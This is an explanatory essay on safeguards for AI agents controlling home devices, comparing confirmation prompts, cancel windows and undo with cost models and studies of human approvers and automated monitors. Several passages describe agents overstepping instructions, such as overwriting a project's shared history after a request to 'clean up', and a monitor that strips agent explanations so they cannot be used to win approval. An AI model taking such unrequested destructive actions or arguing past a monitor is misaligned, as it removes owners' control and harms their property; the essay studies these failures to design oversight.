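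q = F × σ × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴),

where T₁ is the temperature of the element and T₂ that of the object, both in kelvin. σ is a physical constant, and F depends on the surfaces and their positions.

Because radiated heat depends on the fourth power of absolute temperature, an object near a much hotter element absorbs heat almost as fast after it has warmed as before. When a towel in front of a 650 °C element goes from 20 to 100 °C, the heat it receives from the element drops by less than 2 per cent. The towel stops getting hotter only if it loses heat to the room as fast as it gains it, and folded or bunched cloth loses heat slowly.

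Radiant heaters can differ greatly in how readily they ignite cloth. Butturini (2004), a letter from staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to a standards laboratory, describes tests in which cloth was hung over two of them. The cloth charred without catching fire on the first heater, but ignited in under thirty seconds on the second, which gave off almost three times as much radiant heat per unit of area. The commission's own report on fixed heaters (the CPSC report) adds that the second heater had an open coil, while the first had its element inside a metal sheath.

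In the same report, engineers tried to make baseboard heaters ignite cotton. They draped cloth over the heaters, stuffed it inside them, and in some runs bypassed the control that cuts the power when a heater overheats. The cotton never came near its ignition point of about 360 °C. Oil-filled heaters also run fairly cool. The US firearms and explosives bureau, ATF (2018), measured one at its two lower power settings, and the hottest point on its surface stayed just under 100 °C.

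Distance from the heater also matters. Gill (2013), in *Proof of Concept of a Proximity Detector Circuit*, placed a cloth-covered target in front of three 1,500-watt radiant heaters. After ten minutes, the hottest spot on the cloth reached 162 °C at three inches and 109 °C at nine inches. Neither temperature is enough to ignite paper, though leaving a sofa that close overnight would still be worrying. Consumer tests fall between these results and the thirty-second fire. A television report, ABC30's *Consumer Reports test safety of space heaters*, describes a model whose overheating sensor reacted too late, and the test fabric caught fire within minutes. It was the only electric heater in that test to ignite the fabric.

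If the owner in the running example presses "undo" ninety seconds after the heater starts, that is soon enough for almost all of these heaters, but more than a minute too late when cloth is covering the open coil.

Switching a heater off also takes effect gradually. Inside one fan heater that the CPSC engineers tested, the temperature kept rising after the thermostat cut the power, each time exceeding the rating of the wiring insulation. The report also mentions three fires with radiant heaters whose owners wrongly believed they had disconnected them. It found that about two-thirds of the people who could describe the controls of their fan or baseboard heaters said the thermostat had no definite "off" position. An agent that sets such a thermostat to its minimum and records the heater as off would make the same mistake as the radiant heater owners.

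US fire departments responded to an average of 37,365 home-heating fires a year between 2020 and 2024, with 417 deaths a year, according to National Fire Protection Association figures reported by Carrier Management (2026). Space heaters and heating stoves accounted for 47 per cent of the fires and 73 per cent of the deaths. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Heating Fire Safety* reports that portable heaters caused only 3 per cent of home-heating fires in 2017–2019 but 41 per cent of the fatal ones. By those shares, a portable-heater fire was more than twenty times as likely to be fatal as other heating fires, probably in part because many of the others stay inside a chimney or boiler.

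The risk of starting a heater remotely can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't count the hours heaters ran without a fire or separate attended heaters from unattended ones. The risk per start could be higher than it was for these owners, because a person who switches on a heater by hand is in the room and can see the blanket, and an agent usually can't.

### The safe direction

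Several sources tell householders in the United States that they may close the main gas valve themselves but must not reopen it. PG&E, a Californian utility, tells customers to have a qualified person check the system, restore the gas and relight the pilot flames, even if the valve closed unnecessarily. When the gas goes off, flames go out, and when it returns, an appliance without a working safety cut-off can release unburned gas into the house. Opening the valve is therefore more dangerous than closing it, even though "open" exactly reverses "close" in a planner's list of facts.

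Closing and reopening a gas valve therefore need different treatment. If gas may be leaking, the agent should close the valve at once and tell the owner afterwards, because a two-minute cancel window would let another 0.2 cubic metres of gas through an open pipe. The valve should then stay closed until someone has inspected the house, and there should be no "undo" button that reopens it with one tap.

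A machine can take over part of the inspection. DNV, an engineering and certification company, describes a prototype valve that closes at least once a day when nothing is using gas, then monitors the pressure in the pipes for a set time. If the pressure holds, the valve reopens. If it drops too far, the valve stays shut and can raise an alarm. If the boiler needs to run during a test, the valve reopens and the test is postponed. The designers evidently judged a cold house a worse risk than a postponed test. The test can find a leaking pipe, but not an appliance that will leak once somebody turns it on.

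Closing a gas valve can also cause problems, so it shouldn't be the default response. UCLA's *How To Shut Off Your Gas Valve in an Emergency* tells people to do it only if they smell or hear gas, see a broken line, or suspect a leak. In cold weather, an unnecessary closure can be very expensive to reverse, as it was in Rhode Island on 21 January 2019.

That day was among the coldest of the decade there, with temperatures between about −17 and −11 °C. Pressure fell in the pipeline that supplies Aquidneck Island, and that evening the local utility shut off gas to 7,455 customers. The outage lasted seven days and the governor declared a state of emergency, according to the Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers' *Summary Investigation Into the Aquidneck Island Gas Service Interruption* (2019). National Grid (2019), the utility's parent brand, said it would send more than 1,000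 workers to restore service. The state's emergency agency warned residents about frozen pipes and suggested turning off the water at the meter and emptying the taps (AccuWeather, 2019).

A remote command had helped to cause the shortage. At about 7:20 that morning, the pipeline's operators ordered a valve in Weymouth, Massachusetts, to raise the flow from 550,000 to 700,000 dekatherms a day. Because of a programming error, the valve began to open and close repeatedly, and the flow fell to 150,000. The operators could not correct this from the control room. A technician reached the site shortly after nine and had the valve under stable manual control by 10:29. Reversing the command took about three hours, even though professionals were watching their own pipeline and knew it was under strain that day. The investigators concluded that the outage also required extreme demand and the failure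 of a plant in Providence that turned liquefied gas back into vapour.

How long a house can go without heat is easy to estimate roughly. The gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures shrinks by a constant proportion each hour. If τ is the time in which it falls to 37 per cent of its starting value, a house that starts at 18 °C with −14 °C outside reaches freezing after

t = τ × ln(32 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.83 τ.

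That is about 12 hours for a draughty house with a τ of 15 hours, and about 41 hours for a well-insulated one with a τ of 50 hours. A pipe in an outside wall will freeze before the average room does.

For other devices, too, the safe direction depends on the circumstances. Locking the door keeps burglars out, but in a fire the door should be unlocked. Closing a water valve limits a flood, but it also cuts off any fire sprinkler fed by the same pipe. A heater that keeps a water pipe from freezing should stay on. An agent that classifies commands only once, when the owner installs the device, will sometimes misclassify them. It would need to check at least the outdoor temperature and the smoke alarm before acting.

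### Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of help

A designer can put these estimates together in one test. An undo button prevents serious harm only if

t(notice) + t(act) + t(stop) < t(harm).

The first term is the time until someone notices a problem. The second is how long they take to decide and send the command, and the third is how long the device takes to respond, including the seconds a valve needs to close or the minutes a heater needs to cool. The right-hand side is the time from the start of the action until the harm becomes unacceptable. The table compares an owner who is awake and has the device stopped within two minutes with one who sleeps through the alert and wakes eight hours later.

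| Command | Serious harm after | Awake owner | Sleeping owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door, with an intruder waiting | Seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Start an open-coil heater with cloth on it | Under 30 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Open a gas pipe at 6 m³ an hour | 5 to 15 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Run water into a plugged bath | 12.5 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Leave a burner unlit | 1 hour 40 minutes, 5 hours, or never | In time | Too late, unless draughts clear the gas |
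| Turn off the heating at −14 °C | 12 to 41 hours | In time | Probably in time |

The times come from the estimates and tests above and would differ in another house, but their order is less likely to change. For the sleeping owner, undo is reliable only in the last row, and an exposed pipe could make it unreliable even there.

The test also shows a common mistake in setting the length of an undo window. An app might show its "undo" button for ten minutes after every command because that seems generous. For the heater with cloth on it, the button is useless after the first half minute and gives false reassurance after that. For the heating in winter, the button disappears hours before anyone would feel the cold.

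A cancel window is better than undo for the first two rows, as long as the owner is awake and can find out about the intruder or the cloth. An owner who sees only the message "Heater starting in two minutes" won't learn about the cloth from it, so a photograph of the room might help more than a longer countdown.

If no person can be quick enough, the device may have to stop itself. Gill's experiment included an infrared sensor that cut the power when it detected a heated object in front of the heater. This took up to sixty seconds from a cold start and up to ten if the heater was already hot. Gill notes that the sensor can react only after the object has warmed up. The target in the trials stood at least two inches from the grill, so they do not show whether the sensor would cut the power within the thirty seconds it can take cloth lying directly on an open coil to catch fire.

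The designer can also limit the command in advance. If a valve closes by itself after two minutes unless somebody renews the command, it can release at most 24 litres of water at the rate above, even if the owner is asleep. The same limit would keep the release from the open gas pipe to 0.2 cubic metres, well below the 1.5 that the evenly mixed kitchen needs, though perhaps still too much for a cupboard. With the open-coil heater, two minutes is still four times as long as the cloth needs to catch fire, so somebody has to check what is in front of that heater before it starts.

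## Comparing the costs of asking, delaying and undoing

Comparing how fast harm happens with how fast help can arrive shows whether an owner can undo a command in time, but not whether the danger justifies asking first. A prompt takes a few seconds of the owner's attention on every command, including the correct ones, while an undo button requires almost nothing from the owner until something goes wrong. To choose between them, a designer has to express attention, delay and damage in the same unit and weight each by how often it occurs.

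### When to act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) made this comparison for LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something because of it. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment without asking.

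Let q be the probability, judged from the text of the message, that the user wants the action. The *expected utility* of acting is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

expected utility of acting = q × V(wanted) + (1 − q) × V(unwanted)

Here V(wanted) is the value of acting when the user wants the action, and V(unwanted) is the value of acting when the user doesn't. There are similar equations for asking and for doing nothing, and the program picks whichever option scores highest. The values in this table are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

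| | User wants it | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.85 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |

With these values, doing nothing is best if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 22 per cent. Asking is best between 22 and 50 per cent, and acting is best above that. An unwanted calendar window scores 0.85 because the user can close it with a click. If the action were unlocking a door, doing it when the user didn't want it might score 0. The lower threshold would stay at 22 per cent, but the upper one would rise to about 95 per cent, so the program would ask in many more cases.

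Horvitz notes that these values change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting is higher. If a user ignored LookOut's question, the question disappeared after a while and LookOut did nothing.

The equations have no separate term for undoing an action. A designer has to include the difficulty of undoing it in V(unwanted), which hides how much that difficulty differs between a calendar and a door. The equations also have no term for a user who answers the question without reading it.

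### A cost for each pattern

A slightly larger model can separate these quantities. It counts costs instead of utilities, so lower is better.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a command is wrong |
| H | The full harm of a wrong command that nobody stops |
| a | The cost of a prompt in time and interruption |
| d | The share of wrong commands that the person catches at the prompt |
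| F(t) | The share that somebody notices and stops within time t |
| w | The cost of each second of waiting |
| R | The harm that remains after a reversal |

The expected cost per command is then:

- asking first: a + p(1 − d)H
- a cancel window of length L: wL + p(1 − F(L))H
- acting, with undo available for time T: p[F(T)R + (1 − F(T))H]

A prompt adds a burden of *a* to every command, and the wrong commands that get past it still do full harm. A cancel window delays every command, and any mistake that nobody notices before it closes does full harm. Undo adds no burden when the command is right. When the command is wrong, the owner bears *R* if somebody reverses it in time and *H* if nobody does. With no safeguard, the expected harm is *pH*.

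Compared with having no safeguard, a prompt prevents pdH of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if pdH is greater than a. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a more general form of this rule to agents built on language models. Their agent simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its decision, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested it on a guessing game that awarded 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the agent scored 14.14, while the best agent that asked until it reached a confidence threshold, which ignores how much a mistake would lose, scored 11.49.

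### A lamp and a door

The next two examples use invented figures, with costs in US cents. The agent gets one command in a hundred wrong (p = 0.01), each prompt takes 1 cent worth of the owner's time, and the owner catches half of the wrong commands at the prompt (d = 0.5).

If the agent turns on the wrong lamp, the full harm is 2 cents. Someone notices and switches it off 95% of the time (F(T) = 0.95), which reduces the harm to 0.5 cents of annoyance. Asking costs 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.01 cents per command. Undo costs 0.01 × (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2), or about 0.006 cents. Asking is more than 170 times as expensive, and nearly all of its cost is the owner's time. It would not be worthwhile even if the owner caught every mistake, because it would prevent at most 0.02 cents of harm per command on average.

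If the agent unlocks the front door by mistake, the average harm is $50, or 5,000 cents, most of it from the few occasions when somebody walks in. Relocking the door leaves 2,000 cents of harm on average, and somebody does so in time in 60 per cent of cases. The designer could also choose a 30-second cancel window, during which the owner catches 30 per cent of mistakes, while the visitor's wait costs 0.02 cents a second. The costs per command are:

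- asking first: 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 26 cents
- undo: 0.01 × (0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 5,000) = 32 cents
- cancel window: 0.02 × 30 + 0.01 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 35.6 cents

Asking is now the cheapest option for the door, although the agent is as reliable with the door as with the lamp. The prompt prevents 25 cents of harm per door command, compared with 0.01 cents per lamp command.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also compares cases where mistakes are easy to correct with cases where they are not. Its method, REVOIR, weighs the value of asking against the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. The question-answering test had two versions, one in which the agent's answer was final and one in which the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR with a small Llama model asked fewer questions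 and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the agent could not count on a correction. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. All the users were simulated. In the question-answering test, REVOIR penalised only message length, so a wrong answer left no lasting harm once the user had corrected it. The preference for acting first therefore applies much better to the lamp than to the door.

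### When the owner stops reading

The prompt for the door is the cheapest option only because the owner catches half of the mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid software testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the owner does no better (d = 0.136), asking costs 1 + 0.01 × 0.864 × 5,000 = 44.2 cents. That makes it the most expensive of the three options, since undo costs 32 cents and the window costs 35.6.

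Setting the cost of asking equal to the cost of undo gives the catch rate at which the designer should switch:

d* = a / (pH) + F(T) × (1 − R/H)

For the door, d* is 1/50 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.38. The second term is the share of the harm that undo prevents, so a prompt has to prevent slightly more than that to justify the interruption. The owner has to be nearly three times as attentive as the testers for a prompt to be the better choice. For the lamp, d* is above 50, or more than 5,000 per cent, which no owner can reach.

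Anthropic also found that testers' attention declined during a session. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Prompts about lamps can therefore make prompts about doors less effective. Suppose a household's agent issues 50 lamp commands and then one door command. If it asks about everything, the lamp prompts cost 50 cents, and by the door prompt the owner has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of catching a dangerous command, so the door command costs 48.5 cents. If the agent relies on undo for the lamps and asks only about the door, the lamps cost 0.3 cents in total and the door costs 42.5 cents. This reduces the cost of the whole sequence from 98.5 cents to 42.8 cents.

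This is the usual argument for saving prompts for irreversible actions, and these figures support it for the lamps. But making prompts rare isn't enough to justify the door prompt, because a catch rate of 17 per cent is still well below the 38 per cent needed. The owner would also have to read the prompt more carefully. Encouragingly, users of Anthropic's coding tool rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. However, people may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

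A prompt is also useless if it gives the owner no basis for a decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a general framework for agents that act unasked, includes the rule that a question has no informational value if the answer can't change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or would gain by acting. A habitual "yes" comes close to such an answer. An owner may say yes to "Unlock the front door?" out of habit, but might think first if the prompt included a picture of an unfamiliar man on the doorstep.

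### Combining safeguards, and cutting the harm itself

The designer doesn't have to choose only one pattern. The agent can ask first and still offer undo afterwards, which costs

a + p(1 − d)[F(T)R + (1 − F(T))H].

With the inattentive owner, this comes to 1 + 0.864 × 32, or about 28.6 cents. That is cheaper than undo alone, so even a prompt that catches one mistake in seven saves more than the cent it costs.

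The formula assumes that mistakes the owner misses at the prompt are as easy to notice afterwards as any others, which may not be true. A command to unlock the wrong house's door may be obvious both times, while a request from a convincing impostor may fool the owner twice. In the worst case, where the owner would have noticed during the undo window every mistake caught at the prompt, the combination costs 30.3 cents. That is still less than undo alone, but the margin shrinks as the owner tires, and at a catch rate of 5 per cent the prompt prevents exactly as much harm as it costs. An owner who has just approved a command may also be less inclined to check it, which would lower F(T).

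All of these costs are high. At 28.6 cents a time, an agent that unlocks the door three times a day costs the household more than $300 a year, nearly all of it in expected harm. Choosing a different pattern can't reduce that very far, but limiting what the agent can open can, because it lowers H for every pattern. If the agent may open a parcel locker or an outer porch but not the house, and this cuts both H and R to a fifth, then with the inattentive owner asking costs 9.6 cents, the cancel window 7.6 and undo 6.4, all much less than the cheapest option without the limit.

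### What waiting is worth

Economists have a related argument for extra caution with irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop or preserve land. People who leave a forest alone this year can still replace it with a car park next year, but they can't easily reverse that change. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, preserving it for now has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

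Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. Let B(1, θ) be the later benefit of having developed the land and B(0, θ) the later benefit of having preserved it, where θ stands for whatever people don't yet know. The *option value* is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

E means the average over the possible values of θ. On the left, people learn θ before choosing, while on the right they choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns θ first can still make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher points out that even a decision-maker who has no aversion to risk and cares only about averages should value the chance to learn.

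The same calculation works for the door. If a correct unlocking is worth 100 cents to the household, unlocking at once is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49 cents on average. An agent that acts whenever the expected value is positive would unlock the door. But if a doorbell camera will show for certain who is outside, the agent can wait and unlock only for the right visitors, which is worth 99 cents on average. The option value is therefore 50 cents, while waiting thirty seconds for the picture costs only 0.6 cents.

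If the camera is broken, the agent learns nothing and the wait is a pure loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing where further information can't resolve the ignorance. A cancel window usually falls between these cases. If the owner catches 30 per cent of mistakes in that time, the window is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.6 = 14.4 cents, the same amount it saved in the door example compared with acting without a safeguard, which cost 50 cents.

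This also suggests how long the window should be. Each extra second costs w and prevents harm worth pH times the share of mistakes caught in that second. For the door, the designer should lengthen the window as long as each extra second catches at least 0.02/50, or 0.04 per cent, of all mistakes. The owner catches 1 per cent per second during the first thirty seconds, which is 25 times that rate, so a thirty-second window is probably too short.

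Suppose the owner can catch at most 60 per cent of mistakes, however long the window lasts, and catches half of the remaining catchable mistakes in each half-minute. The best window is then about two and a half minutes long and costs 23.9 cents, less than the 26 cents for asking an attentive owner. The window came last in the original comparison partly because thirty seconds was too short. This estimate is optimistic about the window, though, because the announcement may be the only thing the owner can notice before the door opens.

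Waiting can also remove options. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay may avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming. Similarly, holding the "start heater" command until morning saves gas but may let a pipe burst. The designer has to consider the irreversible effects of both acting and waiting.

The argument is simplest for all-or-nothing choices such as unlocking a door, but an agent can also act partially, by opening a valve a quarter of the way or heating a room to 12 degrees instead of 21. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that earlier economists had concluded that the prospect of learning often fails to favour caution when people can choose how much to commit, but argues that these exceptions are special cases with little practical importance. Even so, a designer who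 lets an agent take a small first step should check how harm depends on the step's size. Running a heater on low power might be a cautious compromise, but opening a gas valve slightly over an unlit burner is not, because gas still escapes.

### Harm that grows and errors that spread

The model treats R as one number, although harm often builds up until somebody reverses the command. R should therefore be averaged over the times at which real owners react, including the slow ones. Suppose an open water valve does 5 cents of damage a second. Of the owners who notice, half do so after ten seconds, when the damage is 50 cents, and half after nine minutes, when it is 2,700 cents. The average damage is 1,375 cents. A designer who tested undo only with attentive colleagues might set R at 50 cents. With the door's other figures, undo would then cost 20.3 cents, less than the 26 cents for asking.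 Using the average raises the cost of undo to 28.3 cents, which makes asking cheaper.

Separate commands may also share a mistake. If the agent misunderstands which house it is looking after, the next ten commands may all be wrong, and a one per cent error rate is a poor guide to that day's errors. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models long computer tasks on the assumption that after one wrong step, every later step is wrong too. A user who finds a bad result at a check has to go back to the last approved step, look through the history for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent repeats the work. The program places the checks to minimise the expected total time.

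In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, checks placed this way cut the average task time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29 per cent when the error came early, but lengthened them by 4.5 per cent when it came late. This supports asking early about anything that later commands depend on, such as which house the agent is in.

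Zhou and colleagues, however, count only time as a cost, and their agents can repeat any step. A command that floods a kitchen causes damage as well as delay, and repeating the step does not reverse it. They suggest that future systems should include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent appears.

### An owner who is away

The prompt costs given so far assume that the person answers promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate costs to notifying the person, to answering, and to the time the task remains unfinished, and it assumes that the person is available only now and then. If the owner checks the phone at random moments, every half hour on average, a question waits thirty minutes on average. At 0.02 cents a second, this delay adds 36 cents to the cost of asking about the door, bringing it to 62 cents even for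 an attentive owner.

An agent can avoid much of the wait for an answer by asking before it needs one. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person may answer while the work continues. If a plumber is due at four, the agent can ask at breakfast whether to unlock the door when the plumber arrives. It must still check at four that the visitor is the plumber.

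The owner's absence raises the cost of the other patterns by lowering F, the share of mistakes caught in the window. If half of all commands arrive when the owner can't respond, F for undo falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and undo costs 41 cents instead of 32. The cost of the thirty-second window rises to 43.1 cents. A designer who measures F only among people holding their phones will underestimate both costs.

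The averages are least reliable when someone deliberately times the command. An attacker who can send commands through the agent may wait until three in the morning, when F is close to zero. Undo and the cancel window then allow the full 5,000 cents of harm, while under confirmation the door stays locked because nobody answers the prompt. Suppose attackers time a share s of the wrong door commands this way, and the household has little need to unlock the door at night. With the inattentive owner, asking costs 1 + 43.2(1 − s) cents and undo costs 32(1 − s) + 50s. Asking becomes cheaper when s exceeds about one fifth.

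An attacker who knew the system used confirmation would adapt, perhaps by sending the request at a busy time of day after a long run of harmless ones, so d and F are not fixed properties of the household. A rule in the lock itself that blocks remote unlocking between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. would at least prevent such attacks during the hours when nobody is watching, provided the agent has no command to change the rule.

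## Experiments on people who approve or cancel a machine's actions

The calculations for the lamp and the door depend on the share of wrong commands people catch at a prompt and the share they notice and stop in the time allowed. A designer cannot set either number. Researchers have studied the first with programmers and pilots. There is less evidence on the second, and much of it comes from simulated military drones.

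### One dangerous command among the safe ones

The 13.6 per cent catch rate used for the inattentive owner comes from the largest of these experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned the prompts.

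Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a program that reads each command and decides whether to block it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
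|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, which were evidently harder for people to spot too. Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Combining a prompt with undo can likewise add little protection when both guard against the same mistakes.

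With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. How well the figure applies to other people is much less certain. A tester working on somebody else's project has less to lose than an owner deciding who comes through the front door, but people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than they would at home. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused safe commands, so the comparison covers only one of the two mistakes a reviewer can make. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results in an announcement that the automated check would replace permission prompts as the default.

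The catch rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent during a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Randomising when the command appeared would have ruled this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so. The automated check did equally well early and late, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Tiredness or habit remains the most likely explanation.

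### How users get rid of the questions

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. This figure is worrying because of the tester study. We can't infer much from it alone about users' attention, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if that share were harmless.

The settings people choose are more revealing. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts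 off.

Owners can therefore turn confirmation off after a product ships. If an owner taps "always allow" under "Unlock the front door?", the agent will unlock the door without asking. The app may have no undo button, because its designer expected the owner to approve every unlocking. Catch rates measured in a laboratory don't account for this, because the testers saw every prompt. If an owner catches 13.6 per cent of wrong commands when asked, but is never asked about a quarter of them, the real catch rate is about 10 per cent.

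### A program that answers in the owner's place

The automated check reviews a command before it runs, as a person would at a prompt, but works without anyone present, so it is neither confirmation nor undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that commands on a list of harmless commands skip the check, as do edits to files inside the project. A quick filter, tuned to block when in doubt, checks the rest. If it flags a command, the model reviews the command again at greater length and may allow it.

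The second look blocks fewer harmless commands but misses more cases of overstepping. Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real commands from its own staff. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two stages together missed 17 per cent. That 17 per cent is only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

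In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A check could easily make the same mistake in a home, by treating an owner's request to "get the house ready for my sister" as permission to unlock the door an hour before she arrives.

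The check reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A check like this would not detect a blanket over a heater.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work. Another model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

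### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

An older experiment with pilots suggests that the number of prompts is not the only reason people fail at them, so asking less often may not be enough. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation proposed what to do, and the pilot could disallow it. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene.

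In some of the conflicts, the instruction contained goals that could not both be met. In others, the instruction was sound, but the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did worse with the second type, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute this to displays that gave poor feedback about what the automation was going to do, and to the pilots' trouble forming an expectation to compare it with. Someone without a clear idea of what should happen next is unlikely to notice an extra action. A household prompt can fail in the same way. Even an owner who reads the prompt carefully may approve "Prepare the house for frost" with the heating in mind, when the agent would also shut off the water, including the supply to a sprinkler.

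Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same problem, reports that trust also affected detection. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control missed more conflicts. Pilots with low trust in the automated systems also detected conflicts poorly, which is harder to explain, since suspicious people might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps these pilots also understood the automation less well. The result gives designers reason to doubt that a warning such as "the agent can make mistakes" will do much to improve people's answers.

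These pilots met a conflict on every descent, which may have made them more alert, so pilots on ordinary flights might miss more conflicts. No group had a cancel window, so the experiment can't show that one would have worked better. If the display is the same, a pilot who misses the conflict when asked to approve would presumably also miss it during a countdown.

### Thirty seconds to stop a weapon

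The experiment with four simulated drones did include a cancel window. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the experiment much more fully than the later article by Cummings and Mitchell. Nine of the twelve participants were Air Force officers or officer trainees. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The events included new targets, new threats and a drone that had to return early.

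Three people worked at each level of automation. The first group read the schedule from a table and the second from a coloured timeline. The third had the timeline plus warnings of busy periods and suggestions for spreading out the work. These three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth group the computer did both, and the operator had up to thirty seconds to use the veto box.

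No group used confirmation, although the experiment is sometimes compared with studies that did. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because they considered it similar to the levels they tested on either side of it. This is surprising, since if the operator doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The results therefore compare a cancel window with manual work done with varying amounts of help.

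The cancel window saved time. Mitchell and colleagues counted a drone as waiting whenever it was idle or doing something useless because it needed the operator, and total waiting was lowest in the fourth group. The *p-value* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the level of automation had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. For waiting time across the four levels, it was 0.018. When the fourth group was compared with each of the others, the p-value was below 0.05 only for the table group. It was 0.053 and 0.078 for the other two.

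Between 63 and 72 per cent of the waiting in the experiment happened because an operator hadn't realised that a drone needed attention. Giving orders took much less time, as did queues of drones waiting their turn. A cancel window removes the delay caused by an operator not noticing, because the action goes ahead without waiting for the operator.

The evidence that the window led to more wrong shots is much weaker. The twelve operators destroyed eight targets after being told by message that these were off the list, although the messages appeared in red and came with a sound. Seven of the eight errors came in the busier missions, and the effect of workload had a p-value of 0.034. The p-value for the level of automation was 0.878, which means that if the level made no difference, differences at least as large as those observed would still appear in almost nine out of ten experiments.

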